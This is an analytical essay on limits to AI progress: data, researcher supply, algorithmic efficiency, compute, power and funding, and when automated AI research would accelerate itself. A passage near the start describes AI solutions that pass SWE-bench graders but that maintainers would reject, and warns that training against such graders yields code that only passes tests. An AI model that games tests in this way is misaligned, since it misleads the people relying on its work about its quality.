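A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program's tests in seconds. At ten seconds per test, a million attempts take about 2,800 hours of machine time, which can be split across many machines. A million laboratory experiments at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, and some results would take months. Chan and colleagues cite biology as a field where progress may depend on such slow, expensive and noisy feedback. Mergers and elections are even harder to learn from, because nobody can rerun them to see whether a different decision would have worked better.

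Much of AI research resembles programming, in that an AI system can change a training method, run a small experiment and see whether the result improved. But the largest training runs can last three months or more, and few records show how good researchers choose what to work on. AI companies can at least collect such records from their own staff, which they can't do for almost any other industry.

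Automatic checks can also be misleading. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) notes that on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that automatic graders accept. Training against such a grader could produce code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to use.

### Could AI improve itself without real-world data?

Reed uses this problem to argue that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. He thinks AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests without becoming much better at most real work.

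Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. The internet contains a lot of code, but for most jobs it has only descriptions and advice, with no record of someone doing the work. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Algorithms that learn from fewer examples don't help if there are no relevant examples. Simulations don't solve the problem either, because AI systems can't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job is accurate. Some information also doesn't exist yet, such as whether people will buy a product that nobody has offered for sale. AI companies would therefore have to deploy their systems throughout the economy for them to learn most jobs, with coding as the main exception.

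Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the opposing case, mainly by arguing that learning algorithms generalise much more widely than trained models. A model trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, was developed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Automated researchers could therefore use only digital tasks to develop an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do, then apply it to other work later. They could test it on tasks unlike those used to develop it, such as using accounting software or playing complicated video games.

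Forethought expects data to slow an intelligence explosion for two reasons. Once AI outperforms the best human experts, it has to create better examples itself instead of copying theirs. It will also be worse at using its own inventions, because people have written millions of pages about today's methods and none about new ones. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, and argues that progress would still accelerate because each step would be slowed by roughly the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. But if the second took twice as long and the third four times as long, all three would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought has no measurements that rule this out, though it notes that progress may not have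 slowed in fields where training data is already close to the level of the best experts.

Forethought's distinction answers Reed's claim that learning algorithms need real-world problems to develop on well. However, Forethought's examples are all successes, and many methods that worked in one field have failed in others. Forethought is less convincing on how fast AI would then learn ordinary jobs. It calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. But none of those recordings would show how a decision turned out two years later. Old company records could fill some of the gap, if companies agreed to share them. Forethought's guess that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion therefore seems optimistic for jobs whose results take years to appear.

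Reed and Forethought disagree mostly about what happens after AI can do AI research. Even Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay that point, because models may need separate training for many parts of a researcher's job. But AI companies can produce much of that data themselves, so a shortage is more likely to delay the automation of AI research than to prevent it. AI could then become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at management or biology. In that case, a lack of real-world data could still slow AI research indirectly, by limiting the revenue that pays for chips.

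## The supply of researchers and the rising cost of new ideas

Until AI can do its own research, people have to find the methods that raise algorithmic efficiency. A company can hire researchers much faster than anyone can build a chip factory, but it mostly recruits people who already have the skills. Steady progress requires more and more of these people.

### Who counts as a frontier researcher

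Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of research on AI software, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The vast majority don't work on the most capable systems and are far less able than the best researchers.

The number of people advancing frontier AI is hard to estimate because the available headcounts cover whole companies. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period. Tetley (2026), citing a Financial Times article with two unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI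 plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. OpenAI's research staff has therefore probably grown more slowly than its total headcount.

Headcounts also leave out contributors who work for other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of over $1 billion.

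OpenAI grew tenfold in about four years, doubling roughly every 14 months. Its growth then slowed to 50% in the year to March 2026, a doubling every 20 months, though the plan for the rest of 2026 implied a doubling every 11 months. The field as a whole has grown more slowly. The number of machine learning papers doubles roughly every two years, according to a 2022 analysis cited by 80,000 Hours.

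### How long the pool could last

If the pool of suitable people stays the same size, the runway is the workforce's doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. The table assumes that 10,000 people advance frontier AI today, which is only a guess. If the true number is 3,000, each runway is about 1.7 doublings longer.

| Size of the pool | Workforce doubles every year | Every two years | Every three years |
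|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 300,000 | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 15 years |
| 1 million | 6.6 years | 13 years | 20 years |

Forethought's estimate fits the middle row best. A pool of a million would probably require many people in fields such as physics and software engineering to retrain. Todd's view that hiring will slow in the early 2030s fits either a workforce that doubles about once a year or a small pool.

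The pool of researchers is also growing. If it doubled every two years, as the number of papers does, the runways in the first column would be twice as long. But companies try to hire the best people first, so the quality of new hires may fall long before the pool runs out. Competition for the best researchers also drives up pay, which makes spending a poor guide to staffing. A company that triples its research payroll while salaries double employs only 1.5 times as many people.

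### Why steady progress has taken growing effort

Computer chips are the best-documented case of a technology that improved at a constant rate only because research on it kept growing. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the research effort behind this growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Each unit of effort therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, a decline of 6.8% a year.

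To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of the conglomerates' spending went on semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of male graduates to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired, though some of it paid for equipment and materials. This method gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as they earn less. With other ways of counting the industry's spending, the increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold.

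Intel's own research effort rose 347-fold, because the company was tiny in 1971. OpenAI's headcount may exaggerate the growth of AI research in the same way, since the company also started small and is now one of the field's largest employers.

The pattern also appears outside chips. Bloom and colleagues find that research on crop yields became about 5% less productive each year. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed slightly.

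Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". It argues that each doubling naturally takes more researchers, because after 25 doublings the next one adds tens of millions of times as many transistors as the first. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For AI, exponential growth is the right standard, because performance has risen by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so if efficiency improved by the same absolute amount every year, its contribution to progress would shrink.

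### What happens if the workforce stops growing

Economists describe this relationship with an equation for the growth rate of a technology. Applied to AI software, it is

g = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, g its growth rate, L the amount of research labour and k a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress, and if it is 0.75, they produce 1.7 times as much. Bloom and colleagues use 1 in their main calculations and 0.75 as a check. They expect duplication to matter more when a field doubles its workforce within a year than when it grows gradually.

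The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.67, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take 1.6 times as much labour at the same pace. For efficiency to triple every year, research labour must grow by a factor of 2.1 each year, or 2.7 if λ is 0.75. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which affects whether automated research would accelerate itself.

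The growth of chip research implies a β of only about 0.2 (6.8 ÷ 35, with λ = 1). β is probably higher for AI, because its research workforce has grown much faster. If research labour doubled and efficiency tripled every year, β would be ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63.

Now suppose L stops growing. Each 1% rise in A then lowers g by about β%, so g falls at the rate β × g². Solving this gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

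where g₀ is the growth rate when hiring stops and t is the number of years since then. Threefold annual growth corresponds to g₀ = ln 3, or about 1.1. With β = 0.67, growth slows as follows:

| Years since the workforce stopped growing | Growth in efficiency, at a yearly rate | Total gain so far | Total gain if efficiency had kept tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.3-fold | 3-fold |
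| 2 | 56% | 3.9-fold | 9-fold |
| 5 | 26% | 10-fold | 243-fold |
| 10 | 14% | 24-fold | 59,000-fold |

Much of the slowdown comes in the first two years. A complete stop in hiring is an extreme case, but modest growth in the workforce would not help much. If research labour grew by 20% a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 31% a year.

The equation treats all improvements as small steps along one path. A discovery as large as reasoning models could sharply raise efficiency or open up a new set of easy improvements, and researchers might still make one even if their number stopped growing.

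### How fast efficiency has improved

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency differ widely. In 2024 Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and concluded that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 3-fold a year. A later study by Scher, listed by Epoch AI, gives a median of 16-fold. The newsletter's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning, is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

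Experiments have given lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute used to train a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a gain of 2.1-fold a year. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the best-known public methods and datasets from different years in small training runs and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that better core algorithms have added only about 30% a year since 2018, after developers had adopted the Transformer.

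| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.3-fold | Core algorithms since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself |
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Public methods and data in small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Methods from 2012–2023, extrapolated to a typical notable model |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining of past language models |
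| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training, including reinforcement learning |
| Scher | 16-fold | Mostly pretraining |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. An estimate that covers only algorithms therefore misses most of the gain they measured. Their own experiments leave out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute.

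Improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes they tested together made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Similarly, 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over Patel and Han's six years, far less than the roughly 44-fold gain from multiplying 12 by 3.7.

Large estimates of efficiency growth based on past models also have statistical problems. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and few models are similar enough to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that implies that efficiency grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. The study by Ho and colleagues also assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI cites a critic who calculates that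 this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Some apparent gains come from compute that nobody counted. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. Companies can also count a gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a developer who buys more chips, sees the chips spend more time waiting for data, and then fixes the problem. The fix might look like a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms even though it only returns the chips to their earlier level of use.

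Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small public model, illustrates how modest improvements of several kinds can multiply into a large one. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data, though the split is a guess. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

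A threefold yearly gain is therefore a reasonable working figure for frontier training overall, but it is too high for core algorithms alone and may be too low once reinforcement learning is included. This uncertainty affects estimates of the overall pace of progress more than estimates of how much a hiring slowdown would reduce it. If efficiency has grown steadily while research labour doubled each year, the equation implies that g falls to 22% of its starting value five years after hiring stops, whether efficiency had been growing 2-fold or 10-fold a year. If labour had doubled only every three years, g would fall to 46%. The size of the slowdown depends mainly on how fast the workforce was growing before hiring stopped and how much of its work was duplicated.

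### Why a compute shortage would slow research too

The equation leaves out compute, although researchers need it for experiments and for the large training runs where some improvements save the most.

The best evidence that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run comes from the change from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which takes more compute to reach. When they extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, this change and DeepMind's better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

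Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. Compared with an LSTM, a modern sparse Transformer appears to become 63% more efficient each year simply because developers train with more compute. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, its efficiency does not grow. The 63% figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and it would fall to about 18% if compute grew only 1.6-fold.

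Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which ideas are worth pursuing. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones. Conversely, training a model to reason would probably have achieved little with GPT-2, but it works very well with larger models. Companies with less compute for experiments would miss some good ideas and waste time on bad ones.

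It is still uncertain how strongly efficiency depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude to reach the compute of a typical notable model. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became important. Patel and Han found gains from better data in small runs, so at least some progress doesn't need large ones. Epoch AI also points to a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

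Even so, a shortage of chips would probably slow the search for better methods well before companies ran out of researchers to hire. If a company doubled its research staff every year while its compute for experiments grew 1.6-fold, each researcher would have 20% less compute every year, and about half the original amount after three years. Hiring could make up for this only to the extent that careful thought can replace experiments.

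## Which limit binds first, and how far it would delay AI capabilities

A training run needs chips, electricity, money and data, so the scarcest of them limits progress. Forecasters have been trying to identify the scarcest input since at least 2022. More recently, some have estimated how much later AI would reach a given level of ability if compute grew more slowly.

### Epoch AI's ranking of 2024

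Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) was the first full comparison of the limits. It examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, which would lead to training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took.

For each possible limit, they estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest training run it would allow. They assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get 10% to 40% of the available power or chips. Most of these quantities were uncertain, so they gave each one a range and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from the ranges.

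| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the unavoidable delay as data passes through a model and between chips. Developers update a model after each batch of training text, so the batches must be processed in order. Larger models take longer over each batch and need more text. Bigger batches save time only up to a point, beyond which the model learns little from the extra text. Once models are large enough, a training run can't finish within nine months however many chips it uses, but this limit is still far off. Distance between sites matters even less.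 If data centres were connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, data would spend about 0.11 seconds travelling for each update. That still allows 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ operations.

The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger. The researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would use about 200 times as much as Llama, or roughly 6 GW. They thought the best-supplied American company could get about 8 GW.

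Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and that power would bind first and chip manufacturing second. The order of these limits is much less certain than the feasibility of the runs, because the estimated ranges for power and chips overlap almost entirely. Epoch also thought power would be easier to expand than chip production, because many more companies can build power plants than can make the chips. It didn't try to predict whether anyone would pay for such a run.

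### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, similarly found that training compute could grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030. It named investment as the largest uncertainty. It also estimated that a frontier training run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it was running. If a single run could use at most 26%, the central figure in the 2024 study, the headroom was about tenfold. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the installed stock 2.3-fold, as *AI in 2030* assumed, the runway formula gives 3.5 years, until about early 2029. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 3.3-fold annual growth in the stock, it gives over seven years.

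Power capacity has grown faster than the 2024 study expected. Its central case gave American AI data centres about 6.5 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the worldwide total at about 30 GW by then, so the US is ahead of the forecast if it has at least a quarter of that. Epoch AI also finds that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. On that trend, the largest site would reach 5 GW, the top of the study's range for 2030, in late 2028. Microsoft plans 2.3 GW at Fairwater in 2028, less than half of that.

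Chip supply has tightened in a way the study did not predict. It expected AI to use only about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030, with packaging and memory as the main obstacles. TSMC then expanded packaging quickly, while AI took a larger share of the wafers. In April 2025, Epoch AI researchers projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. They still thought the industry could probably manage the chips and the money, and saw power as the problem.

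### Are chips or power scarcer now?

By 2026, many in the industry thought chips were scarcer than power. Huxiu's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026) describes power as the main constraint in 2024 and 2025, and chip production as the main constraint since then. It puts demand for TSMC's advanced processes at about three times capacity.

Nieboer (2026), in *The Goal*, a note for energy investors, makes the best case for this view. If power were the tighter limit, unused chips would sit in warehouses, and he has seen no sign of that. Owners would also replace old chips with new ones that do more work with the same electricity, so old chips would lose value. Instead, customers are renewing contracts for old chips at higher prices than they first paid. The point about prices is weaker than it looks, because many older buildings can't deliver enough power and cooling to each rack for the newest chips,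 so their owners might keep old chips running even in a power shortage.

Nieboer also calculates that makers of fuel cells, piston engines and small turbines can supply about 25 GW a year, compared with 7.5 GW of new data centres. But Dylan Patel expects the industry to add 30 GW of AI computing worldwide in 2026 and 50 GW in 2027, which is more than this equipment could power. Nieboer expects power to become harder to get as chip supply improves. A large gas turbine ordered today arrives in 2031, and only 5% of the land that developers submit for approval ends up with a working power supply.

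Others think power is already the tighter limit. Morgan Stanley, cited in Okaz's *الرقائق.. تصطدم بجدار الكهرباء* (2026), warns of a gap between the chips that companies buy and the chips they can run. A Stanford teaching page also names energy as the bottleneck, because energy capacity grows by only 15% a year, compared with 45% for chip production and about 310% for demand. But growth rates alone can't show which limit is tighter, because AI could grow much faster than total capacity by taking a larger share of it. AI used only about 8% of American data centre capacity in 2023. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, 15% annual growth in total capacity left room for AI's part to grow by 47% a year.

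Chuang (2026) states a third view in its title, *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because high-bandwidth memory is part of an AI chip. Intel's chief executive expects the memory shortage to get worse in 2027, and forecasts of its end range from 2027 to 2030, according to La Opinión's *La inteligencia artificial se quedó sin fábrica*.

Chips and their memory seem to be the scarcer input worldwide, while power is scarcer at particular sites. Chip orders and grid connection requests are weak evidence of which is scarcer, as Forss (2026) argues in *The AI infrastructure paradox*. The answer matters less for the overall pace of AI than the debate suggests, because if chipmakers suddenly doubled their output, many of the extra chips would have to wait for power.

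### The limits compared

The table compares the limits. Headroom for electricity runs from AI's likely share of American electricity use in 2028 to 40%, and headroom for money runs from 0.7% of world output to 3%. Headroom for text starts from the amount a training run the size of Grok 4's would need.

| Limit | Headroom | Likely date | How gradually it binds | What could relax it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
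| Length of training runs | Less than 2 | About 2027 | One step down, from fivefold yearly growth to about 3.6-fold | Very little |
| Chips and memory | 2 to 3.3 | Tight now, slower growth from about 2028 | Over several years | More lithography machines and memory factories, better chips |
| Electricity and sites | 4 to 10 in the US | Now at some sites, more widely from 2028 | Site by site | On-site gas, batteries, building abroad |
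| Money | About 4 | 2029–2032, or whenever investors lose confidence | Possibly within months | AI revenue |
| Human-written text | About 7 | About 2028 (2026–2032) | Slowly, as repeated text teaches less | Reinforcement learning, synthetic data, video |
| Researchers | 10 to 100 | Early 2030s | Slowly, as the quality of new hires falls | AI that can do research |

The first slowdown will probably come from limits on how long a training run can last, which would affect the largest runs without reducing the compute available for experiments or customers. A chip shortage is the most likely cause of a broader slowdown, and a power shortage is almost as likely. The timing of a funding shortage is the hardest to predict, because investors could withdraw in any year.

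### Forecasts of slower compute growth

In 2025, an Epoch AI researcher said on the organisation's podcast that they expected training compute to stop growing fivefold a year within about two years. They estimated that if training runs did not get longer, compute would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year. They still expected a training run of 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, which is possible even with slower growth, since reaching it from Grok 4 in July 2025 would take growth of about 2.6-fold a year. In November 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. This could be an early sign of slower growth, or companies may no longer publish their figures.

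In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expects funding to limit the growth of AI training systems. He estimates that from GPT-4's training system in 2022 to the one planned at Abilene for 2026, computing power grows 3.55-fold a year and cost grows 2.35-fold. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he doubts investors would pay unless AI had become far more useful. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expects training systems to become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

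A commenter on Nesov's post expects a milder slowdown, with chip output still growing 1.3-fold a year and chips improving 1.2-fold a year. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, which would bring the date forward to about 2045. Investment has also been higher than Nesov feared. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend close to his $770 billion in 2026 alone, though across many sites and not only on AI.

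OpenAI has been raising its capacity projections. Its capacity was 1.9 GW in 2025, and it now expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so OpenAI could still roughly quadruple its compute in 2026.

Dylan Patel's forecast for the whole industry shows a similar gradual slowdown. He expects the gigawatts added each year to grow by 67% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and about 36% in 2029. If each gigawatt also does 1.5 times as much work every year, the compute added each year grows 2.5-fold in 2027 and about twofold in 2029. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects a slowdown after 2028. Several of these forecasts draw on the same few estimates of chip production and spending, so their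 agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of an imminent slowdown have a poor record. The best-known early example is *AI and Compute* (2022) by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the leading model of 2012, an average of 5.3-fold growth a year. CSET was almost certain that this pace could not last, and thought the slowdown might already have begun. It cited the expense of training, a shortage of AI chips, and the data congestion that very large models caused between processors.

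Training compute has instead kept growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI points out that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. The three obstacles CSET described were real, but companies overcame them. Investors paid for much larger runs, chipmakers moved production to AI, and engineers learned to train one model on 100,000 chips. CSET expected developers to rely more on efficient methods and less on compute. Developers did find more efficient methods, but they used them on ever larger clusters.

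Other warnings also came too early, such as the prediction that high-quality text would run out by 2024. These errors are a good reason to distrust any exact date, including 2028. They are a weaker reason to expect growth to continue, because much of it came from AI's rising share of chips and investment, and that share has far less room to rise than it did in 2022.

### From slower compute to slower progress

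*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect AI capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

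Their model has two parts. First, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute (algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C):

Y = F(A × C)

Second, algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments. The equation is the one for research labour in the previous section, with the compute used for experiments, E, in place of the number of researchers. In the long run, this gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

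If a company divides its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow at the same rate. A 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by some percentage s. Adding the direct effect of training compute to the indirect effect through algorithms gives

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The researchers argue that s has been roughly constant, since time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If so, the time horizon's logarithmic growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and the time horizon would take twice as long to double.

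To test whether s is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers used nearly the same training methods within each family, so most of the difference between its models comes from compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, giving an s of about 0.45. If λ/β is 0.95, as an earlier estimate for OpenAI suggests, a tenfold increase in all research compute lengthens the time horizon almost eightfold. The evidence covers only two families, and the gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models.

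### How long the delay would be

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's projections from 2025, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on them seven years later than on that trend. The second delay is longer because AI can currently handle only shorter tasks at 80% reliability, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

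A simplified example shows why the delays are so long. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, close to recent measurements, while compute triples every year. If compute growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year, each doubling takes 2.7 times as long (ln 3 / ln 1.5), or about 11 months. The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates, and how long it would take to get from eight-hour tasks to month-long ones (about 167 working hours).

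| Yearly growth in compute | Time for the horizon to double | Time from eight-hour to month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| 2-fold | 6.3 months | 2.3 years |
| 1.56-fold | 9.9 months | 3.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 10.8 months | 4.0 years |
| 1.4-fold | 13.1 months | 4.8 years |

The date of the slowdown matters as much as its depth. In this example, a year of threefold growth produces as much progress as 2.7 years of 1.5-fold growth. For each year that chipmakers and investors postpone the slowdown, later milestones arrive about 1.7 years sooner.

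This makes the seven-year delay sensitive to the projection behind it, which OpenAI has since revised. Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's figures from a news article with a $350 billion computing bill in its headline. OpenAI now expects to spend about $750 billion through 2030. The two amounts may not cover the same costs, but a larger budget would probably shorten the delay.

The delay would be longer if the levelling-off in the largest models is real. Each further gain would then take more compute, and AI would reach week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

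Recent progress doesn't fit the model well. Time horizons have started to double about every four months instead of seven, although compute hasn't grown faster. The most likely explanation is the one-time gain from reinforcement learning. A new method can apparently matter more than compute growth over a few years, even if compute determines the rate of progress in the long run.

Another assumption of the model is that progress slows as soon as compute does. Another commenter on Nesov's post expects a lag, because companies need time to learn to use large clusters well and can keep finding improvements on the chips they have. He thinks a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would not become obvious in AI progress until around 2031 or 2032. He guesses that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The equation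 for a fixed research workforce gives a little under a year and a half.

The model's most consequential assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. In the model, neither human nor AI researchers can speed it up by thinking harder or choosing better experiments, which rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and apply their forecast only up to the point where such an explosion begins. The seven-year figure therefore estimates the delay if AI cannot replace scarce compute, and does not measure how likely that is. If automated researchers could find better methods with existing chips, the delay could be much shorter, or progress could speed up despite the shortage.

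## When automated research would accelerate itself

If AI did all the research on AI software, each improvement would let the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which would find further improvements. Progress would speed up by itself as long as research capacity grew faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### The threshold for acceleration

In the research equation, g = k × L^λ × A^(−β), research labour L doesn't depend directly on algorithmic efficiency A as long as companies have to hire people. Automated researchers run on chips. If the stock of chips stays the same and efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

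g = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. A doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

Forethought explains the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in 1.5 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling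 takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

The next table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling after AI takes over lasts 30 days, close to the one month in Forethought's examples.

| r | Length of the first five doublings (days) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | A 30-fold gain in about ten months, then ever slower progress |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | A gain of about 4,000-fold every year |
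| 1.5 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | Infinite progress after about five months |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | Infinite progress after less than three months |

If r is below 1, progress slows over time, though it can be very fast for the first year. If r is exactly 1, the growing workforce offsets the growing difficulty and the pace stays constant. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The equation gives infinite results in this case, but it includes no limits. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

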